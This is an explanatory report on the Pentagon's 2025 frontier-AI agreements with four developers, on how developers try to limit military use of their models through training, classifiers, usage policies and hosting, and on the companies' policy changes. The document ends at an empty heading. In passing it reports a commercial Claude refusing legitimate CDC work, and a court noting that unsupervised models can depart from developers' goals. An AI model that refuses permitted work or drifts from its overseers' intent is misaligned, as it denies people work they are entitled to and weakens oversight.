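# The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and what became of the developers' power to refuse military uses

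## How the Pentagon buys AI models and where a developer can set limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with the American AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, and CDAO (2025) described the aim as developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". The awards left open whether a company that sells a general-purpose model to a military can still refuse particular uses of it, and within a year Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon over that question.

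All four companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Most are large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write code and summarize documents. The same model can shorten a maintenance manual or sort intercepted messages, so the terms of sale matter more than they would for equipment built for one job, such as a radar.

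An agentic workflow is a task in which a model plans the steps and uses software tools with little human direction. OpenAI's plans included helping the Pentagon analyze acquisition and program data, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Suppose an officer wants to know which suppliers of truck parts are running late. With an ordinary chatbot, the officer pastes in delivery reports and reads a summary. In an agentic workflow, the officer only states the goal. The model searches the contract database, opens the reports, checks the dates against the schedule and drafts letters to the late suppliers, and the officer may not review any of this work until the drafts arrive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in one of Anthropic's cases, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), that models can depart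 from their developers' goals, and that the risk rises when they act with little or no supervision.

### The buyer

CDAO's job is to spread data tools and AI through the department. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered its creation in December 2021 to replace an earlier AI center, and had it report directly to the deputy secretary. It writes strategy and policy for data and AI, and picks proven tools to expand across the department. It used its own buying authority to make the July 2025 awards. It also launched GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform for generative AI, which reached a million users in 2026 by CDAO's count.

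A month after the awards, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) one level lower, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the earlier center, took it as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. But Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move faster. The change also put CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary who later negotiated with Anthropic over its limits on the use of its models.

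An executive order of 5 September 2025 gave the Department of Defense a secondary title, "Department of War". The House voted in July 2026 to write the new name into law (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026), but lawmakers dropped the provision from the annual defense bill in December, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Congress Rejects Trump's 'Department of War' Rebrand* (2026). Both names therefore appear in contracts and court papers, and "Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

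### A contract outside the ordinary rules

An ordinary Pentagon contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a large body of standard terms. An other transaction agreement is just as binding but is not subject to that regulation. The two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. They can negotiate intellectual property, data rights and payment, and the company usually doesn't have to follow the government's special accounting rules. Pentagon commitments under such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. GAO also warned that these agreements bring weaker oversight of costs and less transparency.

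Because the agreement starts with no set terms, a developer can write its list of forbidden uses into it, but the Pentagon can ask for the list to be removed.

The July 2025 agreements were for prototypes, a word that covers a lot in this part of the law. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype project can be "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Adapting a commercial chatbot for staff work fits comfortably. The project must also meet one of four conditions:

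- a nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

"Nontraditional" is a broad enough category that Microsoft appears under it in GAO's table of the largest recipients. If a project's expected cost exceeds $100 million, a senior contracting official must also determine in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success.

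If the Pentagon chose the participants competitively and they complete the prototype successfully, it can then give them the larger production award without a new competition. The test for success is fairly loose. According to *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, an official must certify that the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the agreed metrics, or produced an unexpectedly good result that justifies production. The official can do so before the project ends, and for only one part of it. For a production award above $100 million, an official must also find that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and the Pentagon must notify Congress.

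HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a republished procurement record, lists OpenAI's agreement as "competed," so the agreement meets the first requirement for this shortcut. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 also widened a related route. Companies that win certain openly competed commercial awards can now receive production contracts without competing again, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). Even the Pentagon lacks a clear picture of how often prototypes lead to production. GAO found that officials tracked production under other transaction agreements, about $2 billion in fiscal 2024, but did not track the ordinary contracts that grew out of prototypes. A developer that quarrels with the Pentagon during the prototype stage therefore risks its chance at a production contract, without knowing how much that chance is worth.

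The headline figures are a poor guide to that value because they are ceilings, the most the Pentagon may pay under an agreement. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's agreement had a $200 million ceiling, but that the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, just under $2 million at signing. The Pentagon can easily stop adding money because it has not promised to spend the rest. A developer that walks away early mostly gives up funding it hoped for but that the Pentagon had not yet committed.

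### Where a limit can sit

A developer can try to limit how its model is used through training, monitoring software, a usage policy, or control of the servers. Much of the public evidence on how these methods work in military systems comes from the Northern District of California's August 2026 order, in a section of facts that, with marked exceptions, neither side disputed.

**Training.** Before delivering a model, developers train it to decline some requests. It can refuse those requests wherever it runs, without anyone monitoring its use. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, before approving it for operations, so they can look for unwanted refusals. After that the model stays fixed, and Anthropic can change its behavior only by training a replacement, which goes through the same testing.

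This limit's weakness is that a model has only the text and data it is given. A request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether the lists contain late suppliers or protesters. Agentic workflows make misuse harder to recognize because they split one purpose into many innocuous steps. If the model goes along with a forbidden use, its training does not alert anyone. Models can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

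**Monitoring programs** separate from the model, often called classifiers, can score prompts and answers for risk as they pass and block some of them. How much control they give a developer depends on who runs them and who can read their output. On the commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes step in. On the version for national security users, the monitor only records risk scores for the customer. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. OpenAI negotiated for more than this in early 2026. It said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would run and update its own classifiers, so that it could check for itself whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits.

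**The usage policy** is the developer's contractual list of what customers may not do. Its great advantage is that it can ban a purpose, such as mass surveillance of Americans, even when each separate prompt looks harmless. A developer that learns of a breach can protest, sue or end the agreement. OpenAI cited termination as the remedy when it explained its own contract.

The developer's main difficulty is learning of the breach. The court described Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so the Pentagon was best placed to detect any violation it committed.

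Such a clause still has some value. The Pentagon spent months in 2025 and 2026 pressing Anthropic to give up its last two restrictions, which it would have had little reason to do if it meant to ignore them. A clause can stop a use when the customer's own lawyers and commanders treat it as binding, but it does much less against a customer prepared to break it secretly.

Whoever runs the servers can cut off access to a model, keep logs and install a new version. A developer that hosts its own model can therefore enforce its policy by cutting off access, but it loses that power if it hands the model over. The court found that once Claude is on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Sometimes the servers belong to a cloud company, which can then cut off access itself.

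OpenAI made hosting central to its case for its 2026 agreement. It said it would supply models only through the cloud and not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone. A model on such a device could steer a weapon without a connection to OpenAI's safeguards. But a military buyer has most reason to fear the same control that lets a developer stop a use. Michael justified excluding Anthropic partly by saying it might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. The government largely abandoned that claim in the California case once it was clear that the company had no such access.

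### From the developer to the user

A developer can deal with the Pentagon directly, as in the July 2025 agreements, or supply a prime contractor, a company such as the data-analytics firm Palantir that holds the Pentagon contract and puts the developer's model inside its own product. CDAO listed several indirect routes when it announced the awards. Staff at military commands and the Pentagon's central offices could use models through an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage. Others would find models built into existing data systems, including the Advana analytics platform and the Maven Smart System. Claude was reaching Pentagon users through partner platforms by March 2025, before Anthropic had its own agreement with CDAO.

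When the Pentagon buys a model indirectly, the developer has to enforce any contractual limit through an intermediary. Anthropic's platform partners accepted its usage policy for Pentagon work, so a complaint about a military unit's conduct would start with a software vendor. The developer is also likely to hear about uses of its model only second-hand, if at all.

Where the model runs depends in turn on how secret the work is. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security rules for the department's computing, sorts cloud services into Impact Levels according to the sensitivity of the information and the harm a breach could do. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four:

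| Impact Level | Information it may hold | Usual connection for Pentagon users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which agencies must safeguard by law or policy | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information needing more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
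| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for SECRET material |

The impact levels skip some numbers and stop at SECRET. DISA leaves anything above that to other policies. Officials still speak of an "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term. The Pentagon used it in May 2026 when it announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). Approval at any level covers a particular service, not everything its maker sells. A model offered inside another company's cloud inherits that cloud's security standing but still needs its own approval.

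GenAI.mil is at Level 5, so its million users work with unclassified material. Secret intelligence and secret operational plans require Level 6 or above. At Level 6, DISA requires the whole infrastructure to be dedicated to government use and separate from the provider's other systems, so a developer's usual monitoring, built for its commercial servers, does not cover it. To watch for breaches on a secret network, the developer needs its own software running there and staff with security clearances, and both require the Pentagon's agreement.

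## How the four companies opened their policies to military work, 2018 to mid-2025

Until January 2024, OpenAI barred its customers from using its models for "military and warfare". Google had pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. Both companies deleted that language before they signed with CDAO. Anthropic kept its general restrictions but wrote exceptions for selected government agencies. xAI's terms never mentioned the military.

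### Google's pledge and its removal

Google supplied image-recognition software for Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot program that used AI to interpret drone video. The work could also improve the targeting of drone strikes, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to withdraw from the program, and the number of signatures later passed 4,000.

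The employees wanted Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). When colleagues pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were doing such work too, they replied that this didn't make it "any less risky for Google", because Google reached directly into the lives of billions of users (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). They objected to Google taking part, even if the Pentagon could buy the software elsewhere.

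Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. More than a dozen employees resigned, wrote Peter Asaro, citing Gizmodo, in an essay supporting the protest. In June Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, in which Google listed four kinds of technology it would not "design or deploy":

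- technology likely to cause overall harm (where the risk was material, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, and any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury";
- technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

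This was less than the letter had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The terms "principal purpose" and "directly" were also open to interpretation. For example, software that labels vehicles in drone footage is arguably a tool for observation, even if someone later fires at the vehicles it identifies. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

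The refusal ended Google's part in Maven, but the project continued. CDAO planned to supply models in 2025 through systems including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of technologies it would not pursue. The list had still been online on 30 January, according to Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. The revised *AI Principles* no longer contain the words "weapons" and "surveillance". They still refer to international law and human rights, but in 2018 that phrase had defined technology Google would not build. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align its work with principles of international law and human rights. It also kept the test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. An employee who disliked a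 weapons contract could therefore still argue that it was unlawful or did more harm than good, but could no longer point to a rule against it.

In *Responsible AI*, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis gave two reasons for the change: AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and there was now a global competition to lead in it. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies that shared their values should help build AI that "supports national security". AI's growth might explain why Google updated a seven-year-old document, but only the argument about competition bears on weapons. A Google spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. The AFP report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), pointed out that the change came a few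 weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

Amnesty International USA called on Google to reverse the change, warning that the company could now sell technology for mass surveillance and for choosing targets. One Google worker described a widespread feeling among staff that the company should stay out of the "business of war", according to Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) said it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but that employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project. The group also took the reversal as proof that voluntary rules cannot replace law. That conclusion is hard to dispute, since Google could delete its principles without anyone's permission.

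Google kept separate rules for its products. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars customers from tracking or monitoring people without their consent and from generating content that facilitates violence. But the policy covers only the products that refer to it, and Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, which a national security agency could readily argue in its own case.

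### OpenAI's move from "military and warfare" to "weapons"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day the company replaced this with a rule against using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. It did not announce that it had dropped the military wording. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change two days later.

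OpenAI dropped its ban on military work as a whole but slightly broadened its weapons ban, which now mentioned using weapons as well as developing them. An army clerk who drafted a supply order with ChatGPT would arguably have broken the old rules. The new policy allowed such work, provided that it did not involve weapons, injury, destruction of property or unauthorized breaches of computer security. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, confirmed that those four bans also applied to the military.

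Felix first explained the rewrite as an attempt to write clear, universal rules that ordinary users could remember. In a later email, Felix said more directly that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company told Army Technology that it had not been clear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such projects. OpenAI removed the entire category, although an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved this fair complaint about the old wording.

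Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in autonomous systems safety who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy put legal compliance ahead of safety. Khlaaf argued that much military work is lawful, but that language models make things up and carry biases, and such errors could kill civilians in war. This criticism applies more to the removal of the deleted ban than to the remaining ban on weapons, which applied whether or not a weapon was legal. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the timing of the change, given the use of AI targeting systems in Gaza, and to the vagueness of the remaining policy.

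Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said OpenAI's revised policy, with its ban on "weapons", might still let the company support the infrastructure of military operations, as long as nobody used its models to develop a weapon in the narrow sense. Suchman thought it would be "disingenuous" to treat the weapon as separate from the command and control systems around it.

The old ban may not have restrained much in practice. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its platform suggested that military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Microsoft, a large defense contractor and OpenAI's biggest backer, was also reselling OpenAI's tools.

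In October 2024 OpenAI published a statement on national security, the same day the White House issued a memorandum on the subject. The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* reported that OpenAI argued democracies should keep the lead in AI. The company kept its ban on developing weapons and described a formal review in which its product policy and national security teams would assess each proposed use, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves To Support Federal Agencies, Prevention Of Cyberattacks*. Its government work at the time consisted of helping DARPA with cyber defense and cutting paperwork at the U.S. Agency for International Development.

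Six weeks later OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes military hardware and software. The companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats in order to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the announcement Anduril published (2024) that the technology would protect American military personnel.

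Some OpenAI employees questioned the deal in internal messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on a Washington Post report. They doubted that the company could limit the technology to use against drones, and asked what would stop its use against aircraft with people aboard. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. Others supported the deal, and management defended it.

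OpenAI did not change its usage policy to allow its counter-drone partnership with Anduril. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists one edit between the January 2024 rewrite and the awards, a January 2025 clarification about what the law prohibits. When the partnership began, OpenAI's customers were therefore still forbidden to "develop or use weapons" or destroy property. The deal fits that text only if software that helps stop a hostile drone does not count as part of a weapon, or if OpenAI granted an exception. Suchman had described this gap eleven months before the deal.

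### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic changed its rules through contracts with particular kinds of customers. In 2024 it made two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available through Amazon's marketplace for U.S. intelligence agencies and through GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work. In the announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic also disclosed "a set of contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for carefully selected agencies.

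The exceptions allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, uncovering covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Selected agencies still could not use Claude for disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, or the design or use of weapons. Anthropic's support page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* also lists domestic surveillance among the uses still banned.

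Anthropic chose peaceful examples, but the category is wider. Analysis of where a foreign unit is massing could help a diplomat prevent a war or help a commander plan a strike. The ban on using weapons would presumably cover the strike, but it is much less clear that it covers the analysis. Suchman saw the same problem in OpenAI's wording.

Anthropic kept the right to decide which agencies qualified. It would consider whether the model suited the job, the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse, the democratic oversight the agency was under, and the agency's willingness to keep talking with Anthropic. As written, the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be, so a model with a higher rating would need a new decision.

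An exception to a usage policy did not remove the refusals trained into a model. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers say they design these refusals partly to match their usage policies. Anthropic later built separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, which run on Amazon's infrastructure.

Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, which built it into software that defense and intelligence agencies used there to process large amounts of data. Anthropic said in July 2025 that this sped up defense work. It justified its government business much as Google and OpenAI did, arguing that democracies had to stay ahead in AI to guard against authoritarian misuse.

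Anthropic loosened its terms for the Pentagon over time, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, neither of which appears in the 2024 exceptions. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security problem in this period. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

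### xAI's silence

xAI's acceptable use policy took effect on 2 January 2025 and is short enough to read in two minutes. xAI (2025) gave its aim as to "maximize your control" over the service while keeping its use lawful and safe. Customers must comply with the law, avoid harming people or property, and respect the company's safeguards. The policy contains no rule for or against military customers.

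Some of its general rules would nonetheless restrict an army that took them literally. Users may not "critically harm" human life, destroy property, or develop biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction. The list omits conventional weapons, although using one would usually break the first two rules. The rules also ban espionage and spying, but as examples of illegal activity, so an intelligence agency acting within American law could argue that the ban did not apply to it. xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* in force at the time of the awards repeat the rule on critical harm and also ban "pro-terrorist activities".

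xAI wrote these rules for consumers, developers and businesses, and it's doubtful that anyone there had a military in mind. The wording on harm and weapons was still the same in August 2026, when the company published its policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026).

### What each company could refuse on the eve of the awards

| Company | Uses its written rules still barred | Room the rules left |
|---|---|---|
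| Google | Monitoring people without consent; content that facilitates violence | No ban on weapons work in the AI Principles; exceptions where public benefits outweigh harms |
| OpenAI | Developing or using weapons; injuring people; destroying property; unauthorized breaches of computer security | Other military work, after internal review; "weapons" had already proved compatible with a counter-drone project |
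| Anthropic | In its Pentagon terms, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare; in its published rules for selected agencies, also weapons design or use and domestic surveillance | Foreign intelligence analysis, and whatever else Anthropic agreed to by contract |
| xAI | Critically harming human life; weapons of mass destruction; destroying property; illegal spying | No mention of military customers or conventional weapons |

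Read literally, OpenAI's ban on weapons was broader than the two restrictions in Anthropic's Pentagon terms, since it covered rifles as well as autonomous drones. The ban also applied to OpenAI's Pentagon pilot, because OpenAI (2025) said when it announced the contract in June that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. But OpenAI could rewrite those policies at any time, as it had in January 2024. Anthropic's restrictions named particular military uses and were part of terms written for Pentagon work, so there was less room to dispute whether they applied. Google had the least explicit basis for refusing. To turn down a weapons project in July 2025, it would have had to argue from international law or from its own weighing of harms and benefits.

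## The awards of June and July 2025: agreements, money and work

The Pentagon listed OpenAI's agreement in its contract notices on 16 June 2025, and OpenAI announced it the same day. A CDAO official then promised partnerships with other frontier AI companies "in the coming weeks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. The announcement on 14 July added Anthropic, Google and xAI. CDAO's press release called all four "today's awards", which is probably why news reports often date them all to 14 July. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, for example, reports that CDAO announced OpenAI's award that day along with the others.

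All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes them as indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the government orders work as needs arise, but that doesn't match the Pentagon's notices or Anthropic's own announcement. Under the nearly identical notices, each company would build prototypes for both "warfighting" and "enterprise" purposes. The Pentagon uses "enterprise" to mean office work such as finance, personnel and procurement.

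The Pentagon estimated that each company would finish its work in July 2026. But Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a copy of the procurement record, dates it from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* gives the same dates for Google.

The fourth record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, names a San Francisco company, AIQ Phase LLC, and doesn't mention xAI. The agreement number comes directly after Google's and Anthropic's, and the dates and amounts match theirs, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the company through which xAI signed.

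### What the companies said they would do

OpenAI's announcement mostly described office work. Besides the work on program and acquisition data, the company would look for ways to improve health care for service members and their families and support "proactive cyber defense". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* reported that the CDAO official who welcomed the deal talked instead about increasing "Joint Force lethality". An OpenAI spokesperson gave DefenseScoop a broader account, saying the pilot could draw on any of the company's services and would explore how its tools could improve "military operations".

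OpenAI's one public condition was that every use must follow its usage policies, which included a ban on weapons. That could have excluded much of what CDAO planned to do with AI. In 2024 the office had said that its new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would work on warfighting uses including weapons development and testing, uncrewed and autonomous systems, and operational planning. The ban clearly covered weapons development, but operational planning fell into the gap that Lucy Suchman had described.

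Anthropic planned three kinds of work. It would help the Pentagon find promising uses of AI and build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning its models would be trained further on military material. It would work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI. It would also exchange technical findings, performance data and feedback from operations with the Pentagon. Anthropic presented its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude was suitable for sensitive work.

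Google offered its Tensor Processing Units (chips for training AI models), data centers in the contiguous United States, and AI agents through its Agentspace product, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, used its award to launch a product line called Grok for Government. It promised custom models for national security and scientific work, some of them for classified networks. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI would also supply engineers with security clearances. GovConWire's *Elon Musk-backed xAI unveiled a suite of frontier AI products* adds custom applications for health care and basic science. Any federal agency could now buy xAI's products through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, so the company had a sales channel well beyond the Pentagon.

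### What was in the contracts

The public knew little more than this for over a year. Then a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes them. The stated aim was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements state the same hope that working together would refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

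The Pentagon and the companies were to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models performed and how the technology was likely to develop. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google would also brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on "responsible AI".

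The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Khlaaf argued that AI companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favored risks that suited them, such as an arms race. The objection is reasonable where the Pentagon has no other assessment to compare with the company's. But a developer usually knows about its next model before anyone else does, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask for its forecast.

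Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, said such close cooperation "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies claim to have placed on military use. Goodfriend pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed agreements that mentioned autonomous systems. The two don't quite conflict, because an autonomous system can be an unarmed supply drone. A company whose engineers work alongside military users also has, in principle, a better chance of noticing a forbidden use than one that only sells access, but Anthropic seems to have learned little this way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know when Bloomberg asked him whether the company's tools had played a part in a 2026 airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

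The Intercept quotes no clause on forbidden uses from the original 2025 agreements, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's own statements are the main public evidence of what those agreements allowed the two companies to refuse. Later versions of the agreements added to the Pentagon's purchases, but officials blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

Officials released a passage from a version of OpenAI's agreement, labeled P00003, that called for the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the Pentagon on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003. OpenAI said that the released text was an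 earlier Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase about refusal rates, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and a few days later said it was not the final text. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase appeared in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date.

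It is hard to tell who is right without that version. But OpenAI concedes in its explanation that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. If the explanation is accurate, the company also turned down a contract term in early 2026 and kept its contract.

On 27 February OpenAI signed another amendment, which extended the work to classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The amendment keeps the section on mission models, but this time officials redacted all of its text, as well as all the text of a new section headed "System Oversight".

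### The money

The $800 million figure is the sum of the four contracts' ceilings. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* cautioned that the Pentagon would spend that much only if it exercised every option, "which isn't guaranteed". At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company from its research and development funds, or $7,999,992 in all, about 1% of the $800 million. NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition* describes the $2 million as a minimum, with any further money depending on how each partnership went.

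OpenAI's agreement guaranteed only a small part of its headline figure, so the contrast Breaking Defense drew in June between the award and big technology contracts is weak. Those contracts have huge advertised totals over many years, but they also guarantee only a small part of the money. OpenAI's agreement was, however, shorter than most.

Even the full $200 million ceiling was small relative to OpenAI's revenue. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* put the company's annualized revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) at $10 billion in June 2025. The ceiling was 2% of that, or about a week's revenue. At that rate, OpenAI would take in the $2 million that the Pentagon actually committed in less than two hours.

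It's harder to find out what the Pentagon paid later. The journalist Jack Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements don't appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site, and that the government had begun closing anonymous access to the older procurement database that did list them. That leaves commercial copies of federal records, such as HigherGov's.

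| Company | Start | End date on record | Obligated on record | Record last modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | 15 June 2027 | $2.0 million | 31 March 2026 |
| Google | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| Anthropic | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| xAI, presumably as AIQ Phase LLC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

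The records for Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase stop a month after the awards, so they can't show any later payments. OpenAI's record is more useful because it shows changes to the agreement. HigherGov notes that the agreement originally ran to June 2026 and that the Pentagon later extended it by a year. The extension only gave OpenAI the same two years that the other companies had from the start, so it is weak evidence of the Pentagon's confidence in the company. Over the same period the agreement's recorded value rose from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, which looks like a bookkeeping change.

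HigherGov also describes OpenAI's agreement as "100% funded", which is misleading because the database lists the money committed so far as the agreement's full potential value. The Pentagon notice reproduced on the same page gives that value as $200 million. The record also places the work in Las Vegas, while the notice places most of it in and around Washington.

Poulson also found $2 million obligated under OpenAI's agreement. This only weakly confirms HigherGov's figure, since both probably relied on the same federal data. But the record postdates the two February amendments, so any substantial new money they brought OpenAI had not reached the public record by the end of March 2026. The Pentagon could also have paid for OpenAI's models through other contracts or classified spending. OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to U.S. Cyber Command.

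The Pentagon later canceled Anthropic's agreement, as Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reported. At that point, the only committed money on public record was the original $1,999,998. The companies had more to gain from possible production work. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the pilot was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". HigherGov lists all four agreements as competed, so each company could receive a production agreement without another competition if its prototype succeeded.

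### How xAI joined the list

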